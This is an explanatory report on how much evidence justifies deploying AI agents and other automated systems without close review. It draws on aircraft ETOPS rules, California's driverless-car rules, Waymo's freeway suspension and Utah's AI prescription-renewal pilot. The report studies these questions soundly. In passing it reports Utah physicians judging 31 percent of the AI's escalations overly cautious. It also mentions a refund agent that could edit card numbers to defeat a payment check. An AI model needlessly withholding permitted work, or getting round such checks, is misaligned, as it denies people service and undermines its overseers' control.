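An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. With six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 percent.

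Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can run automated tests and keep whichever attempt works. LEAF reports a similar measure, the share of tasks a model completes within three attempts, which raises GPT-6 Astra's result from 50 to 86.7 percent. A shop usually can't use the best of three refund decisions, because the first one may already have sent the money.

Two agents can have the same 80 percent success rate but differ in consistency. The first always succeeds on four requests out of five and always fails on the fifth, while the second has an 80 percent chance on every request. For *k* = 4, the first has a pass^k of 80 percent and the second only 41 percent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency separately by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. For *k* = 3, that ratio is 1 for the first agent and 0.64 for the second.

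The intraclass correlation measures the same property. If the average success rate is *μ*, then

pass^2 = *μ*² + *ρμ*(1 − *μ*).

Mustahsan and colleagues compare two hypothetical evaluations that both have 73 percent accuracy but have correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. This formula gives pass^2 values of about 66 and 59 percent, respectively. With a higher correlation, repeated runs are less informative about other tasks, but the agent's behaviour on a given task is more predictable.

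Predictable failures are easier to manage if the shop can identify them. If the agent always gets requests about damaged electronics wrong, the shop could send them all to a clerk. An inconsistent agent might refund one customer and refuse another with the same broken kettle, which is unfair and harder to prevent. But consistency alone isn't enough, because an agent can consistently make the same wrong decision.

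Live records rarely allow a direct estimate of pass^k, since each request normally arrives once. The shop could replay a past request several times, or have a simulated customer rephrase it. This would be useful in a gate, but it can't replace a large sample of different requests.

### Failures too rare to measure

A very low failure rate is hard to demonstrate with the rule of three. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million cases, the shop would need about three million clean ones. At two minutes per case, a clerk would need 100,000 hours to grade them. A program could check for some failures much faster, such as a payment to the wrong card, but it couldn't reliably judge whether the agent had given a customer dangerous advice about a faulty heater.

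Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single test system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

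Such a strict requirement isn't unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft may also have many systems that need to be this safe.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate its death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would need about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion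 miles, which would take 400 years.

Developers fix each fault they find and use reliability growth models to estimate how safe the repaired software will be. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as its developers removed the first six faults. According to the model, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The early faults were easy to find because they caused so many failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

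Running tests faster than real use can help with tasks that come up slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aviation standard if testers could run each test in a tenth of a second. This could help with agents that make a few important decisions a day. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to check whether each answer was right, and the test cases still have to resemble real ones.

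Targeted tests can provide much more evidence per case. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that gives no harmful answers on a safety benchmark of 520 prompts. This clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the harm rate is one in 2,000 as if it is one in 1,000, so it barely distinguishes between the two rates. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack works 90 percent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time on a safe one. A single failure of this attack is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts are that the harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. These rates are invented, and in practice it is hard to find an attack that separates safe from unsafe models so well.

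The number of cases needed also depends on how many attempts the agent will make in deployment. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that the risk of completion is below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only ten attempts. A test of single attempts could therefore greatly understate the risk from an agent that saves its work and keeps trying.

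Some failures can be ruled out by design. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, but that a proof covering part of the inputs reduces this number in proportion. With a proof covering 99 percent of expected use, 30 million runs would be enough. The shop could program the refund agent's payment service to reject any card except the one used for the purchase. If the payment service worked correctly, this would do more to prevent payments to strangers than any feasible number of test cases.

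### Combining operation with earlier evidence

A shop usually knows something about its agent before the first live request. It may have tested the agent, inspected its safeguards and used similar software. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how likely each failure rate seems before the new data, then update it with the operating record.

When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with essentially no prior knowledge who sees a period without failure should expect a 50 percent chance of a failure in the next period of the same length. After 28,000 clean actions, such an observer would give even odds of a critical incident within the next 28,000. At 50,000 actions a day, the agent would complete those in less than 14 hours.

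A good record with similar products helps only modestly. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently safe systems in ten attempts, and an observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. They conclude that even good process combined with long testing falls well short of proving extremely low failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but mentions the same difficulty.

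Conservative Bayesian inference is the most developed response. An assessor rarely has good grounds for a complete prior, and choosing a convenient one can add false confidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require the assessor to state only three things: a target failure rate *ε*, the confidence *θ* that the system already meets it, and a lower bound on the failure rate. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with these statements gives the least favourable conclusion.

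For a record with no failures, the number of cases needed to show with confidence *c* that the rate is below *p* is approximately

*n* = ln[(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) × ((1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*)] ÷ (*p* − *ε*).

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's example. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, it takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that the car is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident, it takes 476 million miles.

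The saving comes almost entirely from the prior. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that a car is far safer than required is already at least 90 percent confident that it meets the requirement, so driving only has to raise that confidence to 95 percent. If the prior confidence were 95 percent, the formula would require no driving. The method usefully makes this dependence explicit, but it provides no way to check whether the 90 percent is justified.

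Under these assumptions, the method can also never support a claim that the car is safer than the target *ε*, however long it drives without a death. A single death greatly increases the mileage required. In one example, the method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand.

The basic method assumes a constant failure rate, independent events, and a system and environment that don't change. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows one failure to make the next more or less likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives earlier experience partial weight when a vehicle moves to a new setting. But each extension requires another judgment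 from the assessor, such as how likely failures are to be related.

The quality of the records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that logs that count a system's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A refund log should therefore record whether each mistake was a wrongful refusal or a payment to a stranger.

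Suppose the shop wants 95 percent confidence that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in 10,000 requests, and its target is once in a million. If it is already 90 percent confident that the agent meets the target, it needs about 7,500 clean cases. At 50 percent it needs about 30,000, which is roughly what the rule of three gives, and at 10 percent it needs about 52,000. A payment service that rejects unfamiliar cards, and that the shop has tested thoroughly, might justify that 90 percent, but a developer's assurance that the agent is very careful would not.

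## What happened when aircraft and driverless cars were approved on operating records?

Regulators used operating records to decide approvals long before companies had AI agents to certify. Fatal accidents are too rare to count before approval, so US aviation rules rely on engine shutdowns, which are much more common. California requires makers of driverless cars to complete a minimum number of test miles and submit a written safety argument.

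### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it has to land before the other one fails. US rules therefore kept most twin-engine flights within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. The FAA's current guidance circular for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), measures this time at one-engine cruising speed in still air.

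The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow longer routes in 1985 under a programme known as ETOPS. New aircraft had become more reliable and could carry more over longer distances, according to the FAA (2003). Its first ETOPS circular, issued in 1985, allowed diversions of up to 120 minutes, and a 1988 revision raised the limit to 180.

The standard route to approval depends on the record of one combination of aircraft and engine. FAA's *Appendix K* requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across all aircraft worldwide with that combination. The FAA may accept fewer hours if other factors compensate, such as experience with a similar aircraft, but a significant part of the experience must come from the candidate aircraft. The worldwide fleet must also have a low enough rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over the past 12 months. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* explains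 that every shutdown counts, whatever the cause.

The rate has to stay low after approval. The federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile sets stricter limits for longer diversions:

| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Estimated chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, at first | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 120 minutes, after required repairs | 0.02 | 1 in 78 million |
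| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| Beyond 180 minutes (here 240) | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million |

The last column is a simple calculation that isn't in the rule. If *λ* is the shutdown rate per engine-hour, *h* the length of the flight and *d* the length of the diversion, the chance that one engine stops and the other then fails during the diversion is about

2*hλ* × *dλ* = 2*hdλ*².

Doubling the diversion time doubles this risk, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. An aircraft with a better record can therefore fly further from an airport and still be safer overall.

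The calculation overstates the risk in one way, because an aircraft spends only part of its flight at the maximum distance from an airport. But it assumes that the engines fail independently, although bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake could stop both. ETOPS airlines therefore avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines.

The required record is large but leaves the true shutdown rate uncertain. At the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would have five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. With five shutdowns, the upper 95 percent confidence bound is about 0.042 per 1,000 hours, or about twice the limit. The FAA compares the observed rate, not the upper bound, with the limit, so a somewhat worse engine could pass by luck. It probably wouldn't keep its approval for long, because a fleet of 200 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day adds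 about 1.5 million engine-hours a year, enough to show that the true rate is twice the limit.

Around 2000, the fleet had about 0.01 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, half the maximum allowed for 180-minute approval, according to Defense Daily. That is one shutdown in roughly 6,200 eight-hour flights. It is hard to know how much the gate contributed to this, because engines were improving anyway and ETOPS also required extra backup systems and special maintenance. Supporters quoted by AOPA credit those systems and maintenance for much of ETOPS's safety.

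### The Boeing 777's approval without a service record

A new aircraft hasn't accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, so airlines would normally have to fly it on shorter routes first. Boeing wanted the 777 to cross oceans from the start, and in 1995 the FAA approved it for 180-minute diversions shortly before its first passenger flight.

Boeing and its engine supplier had to provide other evidence. They reviewed what had caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft and showed how the new design dealt with those causes. They ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights, then flew a test aircraft through 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. They also needed a system for reporting and correcting faults once the aircraft was carrying passengers. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) later codified the programme and included a similar route for other new aircraft.

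These tests alone could not have shown that the shutdown rate was low enough. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted five hours, they would have provided only 10,000 engine-hours. With no shutdowns in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, 15 times the limit for 180-minute approval. The approval therefore depended largely on how well engineers understood the causes of engine failure. The decision seems to have been sound, since the 777 later gained approval for 207 minutes on some routes.

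A shop that wanted to skip the trial for its refund agent would need a similar argument, in which it listed the known causes of wrong refunds, showed how the design prevents each one, and tested those safeguards under realistic conditions. This is harder with an AI model. An engineer can often trace an engine shutdown to a cracked blade or an oil leak, but it may be impossible to explain why a model misread a customer's message.

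### California's steps for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before offering driverless rides to the public. It adopted new minimum test distances in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

| Permission sought | Test miles required, cars | Test miles required, heavy trucks |
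|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless service | Another 50,000 without a driver | Another 500,000 without a driver |
| A listed change to an existing service permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* contains the first requirement, and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the other two. Listed changes include a new type of road, a new area, or a top speed raised by more than 15 miles per hour. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage, and truck companies may drive many of their miles in other states.

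Companies must drive these miles throughout the "operational design domain", the roads, places, times and weather for which they designed the system. This domain is similar to an agent's approved scope. Companies also submit data on collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic. The DMV approves a service if it is satisfied that the service poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term. They also set no maximum crash rate.

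The minimum distances are too short to provide much evidence about the risk of death. A company can meet the 100,000-mile requirement with ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day for 100 days. If no one dies over that distance, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 3,000 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2,750 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The test miles may reveal common faults, but most of the evidence about rare ones has to come from the company's safety case, a structured argument that its engineering has removed unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case.

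California also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system stopped driving, even if a test driver had taken over as a precaution. Disengagements were easy to count, but the California DMV concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A cautious company that told its drivers to intervene early could look worse than a careless one. Under the new rules, companies report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. These failures are more relevant to safety, but deciding which events to report takes more judgment.

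### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published more about its approval process than the state requires. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before releasing a new configuration of software and hardware.

For the engineering criteria, reviewers check whether the company has analysed foreseeable hazards, dealt with cybersecurity weaknesses and verified each safety requirement. An unverified requirement doesn't automatically block a release, but the company must assess and track the resulting risk.

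Other Waymo criteria concern driving. In collision-avoidance tests, another road user creates a dangerous situation, and Waymo compares its system with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger. The system must meet a separate minimum score for each group of scenarios. For another criterion, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out.

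The company also sets targets for cars that stop in bad places, break traffic rules or come close to pedestrians and cyclists. It examines how the system performs in situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often the company still discovers new situations of this kind. If it discovers them often, many others probably remain unknown. The refund shop could likewise record how often its weekly review finds a new kind of mistake.

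The reviewers consider the 12 results together instead of combining them into one score, because Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can currently add up all the risks in a single number. The planned size of the service also affects what risk the reviewers accept. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo monitors after release whether the cars meet the metrics used for approval.

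This process avoids relying too heavily on one average, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, leave out the numerical targets because they want industry and regulators to agree on the measures first. Outsiders can therefore learn what Waymo considers, but not how close a particular release came to failing. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness.

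### Waymo's record against human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to the company's analysis, the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

In its published comparisons, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road-safety agency, including those that another driver caused. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It then adjusts this rate for unreported crashes and for differences between where its cars and human drivers travel. Without the location adjustment, the comparison could match driving on busy city streets against driving in quiet suburbs.

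The adjustments are open to objection because the company chose them, but they would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole difference. If the correction for unreported crashes had raised the human rate by half, removing it would still leave Waymo with 73 percent fewer injury crashes.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. This matters more to a careful driver deciding whether to take a Waymo than to a city deciding whether to allow the service.

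The record is also much weaker on deaths than on injuries. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has repeatedly argued that Waymo's mileage is too small to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The injury result is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than typical drivers where they have operated, but it doesn't show that they handle every situation well.

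### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, and a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

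The California DMV called Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard", which its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) defines as a condition in which severe injury is substantially likely before the department can finish investigating. An earlier restriction and corrective steps, after similar incidents on May 18, had not solved the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

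Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

The suspension is consistent with the 82 percent figure, because a serious weakness can have little effect on an average if it appears only in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.72, which is 82 percent fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 1,000 is near a freeway closure, where Waymo's cars have 40 injury crashes per million miles, ten times the average human rate. Their overall rate would rise only to about 0.76, still 81 percent below the human rate.

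The real incidents affected the average even less, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury count. But workers may be standing on the road because they expect the closure to keep traffic away, so the DMV had good reason to act when cars entered closures instead of waiting for an injury.

A mileage requirement can miss the same weakness. If a car meets a freeway closure once every 5,000 miles, 25,000 test miles would include about five closures. To show with 95 percent confidence that the car wrongly enters fewer than 1 percent of closures, it would need 299 encounters without a mistake, or about 1.5 million miles. A company could accumulate encounters much faster by staging closures on a test track, although the cones and signs might be tidier than on a real road at night.

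Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, before the 2026 minimum, so the minimum didn't cause its problem. But the new rules don't fully solve it. Companies must name any conditions, including construction zones, in which their cars can't drive reliably, but their cars don't have to encounter the conditions they supposedly can handle a minimum number of times.

A temporary freeway ban seems reasonable while Waymo looks for the reason its cars drove into construction zones. Many cars running the same software can repeat the same mistake, and the workers at risk gain little from the rides. One could still argue that the DMV should have compared Waymo with human drivers, who also drive into construction zones. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, the ban could cause injuries by moving passengers into cars with human drivers, but we can't tell from the overall injury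 figure how the cars perform on freeways.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has addressed the problem. The rules don't set a required number of successful encounters. Since the steps taken after May didn't work, the DMV should probably ask for results from real or staged closures as well as a description of the repair. Waymo can still collect some of this evidence because it is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

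### What carries over to software agents

ETOPS works partly because an engine shutdown is a warning sign but rarely causes a disaster. A shop could look for a similar warning in its refund agent. If the payment service blocks refunds to unfamiliar cards, the shop can count how often the agent attempts one, even though the money isn't sent. If the agent tries this once in 1,000 requests and the block fails once in 10,000 attempts, a refund reaches an unfamiliar card about once in 10 million requests.

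As with two engines, this calculation fails if one fault defeats both protections. For example, an agent that can edit the stored card number could cause the payment service to accept the wrong card. The shop would need to remove that permission before relying on the estimate.

The freeway case supports separate pass marks for rare but dangerous conditions. An agent could decide 98 percent of refunds correctly and still mishandle every refund on an order paid for partly with a gift card. If such orders are 0.5 percent of requests, those errors would lower the overall score by only half a percentage point. The shop could require a minimum number of gift-card cases before approval, or leave those cases to clerks. If the problem appeared later, the shop could withdraw the agent from gift-card orders and let it continue with the rest, much as the DMV left Waymo's street service running.

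Agents can build up an operating record faster than aircraft can. For a twin-engine aircraft, 250,000 engine-hours is about 15,600 eight-hour flights. An agent handling a shop's 10,000 monthly refund requests would reach 15,600 cases in less than two months.

An aircraft engine changes slowly, so last year's shutdown rate is a good guide to this year's. Most roads change slowly too, but a construction crew can close one overnight, and Waymo's cars had trouble with such closures. An AI agent's model, instructions and tools may all change within a month, which can make a large operating record out of date before the review is finished.

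Agents' mistakes are also harder to count. Pilots know when an engine has stopped, and crashes that injure people usually leave police, medical or insurance records. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, there may be no such record, so the shop might find the mistake only if someone reads the case.

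## Does a record made under human review justify removing the review?

In a supervised pilot, a person reviews each case, and a high approval rate can come from a good agent or from an inattentive reviewer. This makes the rate an uncertain reason to let the agent work alone, though the Agentic Trust Framework promotes agents partly on this basis. Utah faces this problem in a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. A physician approves every renewal for now, but if the results are good enough, physicians will eventually see only a small sample.

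### How Utah's pilot works

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. It doesn't cover federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

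A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners, although news reports often give 191.

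Physician review becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

Published accounts of these phases differ. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) described phase one as the first 250 prescriptions, while the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gave 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians would check 10 percent of cases in phase two. The agreement counts patients, not prescriptions or patients per drug class, and requires physicians to review every decision in phase two.

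Counting patients is different from counting renewals because one patient may renew several drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third. The 250 patients could therefore produce 500 renewals, though these would provide less evidence than 500 independent cases. With 192 drugs on the list, some could also leave phase one without any reviewed renewals.

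The agreement names several benchmarks for phase one, including the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but it sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two can begin. Phase one is therefore a performance gate with no published threshold.

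### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because without one, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

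The state refused the next day, arguing that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. According to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026), the members present on May 21 voted unanimously to ratify the letter. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

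The state's reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but it doesn't settle the larger disagreement. Phase one is supposed to show whether physicians can stop reviewing every renewal, so their presence during phase one can't be the reason later phases are safe.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the remaining 9 percent. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

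The AI and the first physician disagreed on about 15 of every 100 requests. In roughly nine of these, the physician thought the AI was too cautious, and in six or seven, the physician wasn't ready to renew. This is mildly reassuring, since an unnecessary escalation usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This figure could not have been lower than the original 91 percent, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. If two physicians had reviewed every case and both had to approve, the figure could not have been higher than 91 percent.

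The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The published accounts don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Because the pilot was still in phase one, the results probably come from at most 250 patients. If there were 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals, and a 97 percent rate would leave about four that neither physician found appropriate. The upper 95 percent confidence bound for the share of such renewals would be about 6 percent, twice the observed share.

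About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its web page on the pilot. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. This analysis would miss any case in which the AI and the physician made the same mistake. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

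The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This result would be useful if pairs of physicians had judged the same randomly selected cases without seeing the AI's recommendation, but the slides don't describe the comparison. The state has also started an independent evaluation to check the data Doctronic reported.

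Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of July, the only paper about its technology was by company scientists and had no independent review. In the 500 urgent-care visits that paper covers, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should continue a drug they have taken for years.

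About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. In October, Utah approved three more pilots, for first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could also end up running without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) describes contracts with two large health systems to test tools and report back.

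*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the pilots it covered on October 9, about two weeks before Doctronic's original 12 months were due to end. It is unclear whether the state has extended the agreement or allowed phase two to begin, or what the independent evaluation found.

### What an approval rate measures

Suppose a clerk reviews 10,000 decisions by the refund agent. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the clerk catches, then

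approval rate = 1 − *es*.

This assumes that the clerk never rejects a correct decision. Two quite different situations can then produce the same approval rate.

| | Attentive clerk | Inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 400 (4%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions the clerk catches | 400 (all) | 400 (40%) |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% |
| Mistakes that reach customers with review | 0 | 600 |
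| Mistakes that reach customers without review | 400 | 1,000 |

The shop can still tell from the approval rate how many mistakes the review prevents, because removing the review adds 400 mistakes in both cases. If each mistake costs $200 and review costs $1.50 per request, the clerk prevents $80,000 of losses for $15,000, so the shop should keep the review in either case.

But a gate for unsupervised work has to establish how often the agent is wrong, and the approval rate alone can't do this. An error rate of 4 percent is only slightly above the 3.75 percent at which the agent would break even with the clerks in the earlier example, whereas 10 percent is far above it. The approval rate also overstates the agent's accuracy most when the review is worst. If the clerk approves everything without reading it, the approval rate is 100 percent however many mistakes the agent makes, and removing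 the clerk changes nothing.

In Utah, 3 percent of the recommended renewals remained in doubt after the second review. If all of these were mistakes, the AI's error rate depends on what share of its mistakes the physicians caught.

| Share of mistakes caught | AI's error rate | Mistakes that got past review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 75% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% |

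The published results don't show which row is right. The physicians didn't approve everything automatically, because they questioned roughly one in 11 recommended renewals and criticised many escalations. They probably also knew that the state and the press were watching.

The reviewing physicians may still have missed some mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, and it is hard to stay alert when nearly every suggestion is fine. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a covering clinician in conventional primary care often works through a queue of renewal requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests, though precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. A physician used to that routine might review the AI's renewals in the same way.

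The reviewers' incentives could matter too, because they work for a company that benefits when they agree with its product. The licensing division has also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. This protection makes sense in phase three, when physicians won't see most renewals. If it also covers the reviewers in phase one, it gives them one less reason to be careful.

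The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from what the AI had gathered, so even a careful physician could miss a mistake if necessary information was missing. A patient might not mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a recent pregnancy, and Surescripts might not show it either. The AI and the physician would then agree on a renewal that checking the patient's full medical record would have prevented.

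The office considered requiring access to that record but decided this would exclude too many patients, since by one estimate about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline both. This should help some patients, but for the others, a high approval rate will still be weak evidence about facts that neither the AI nor the physician had.

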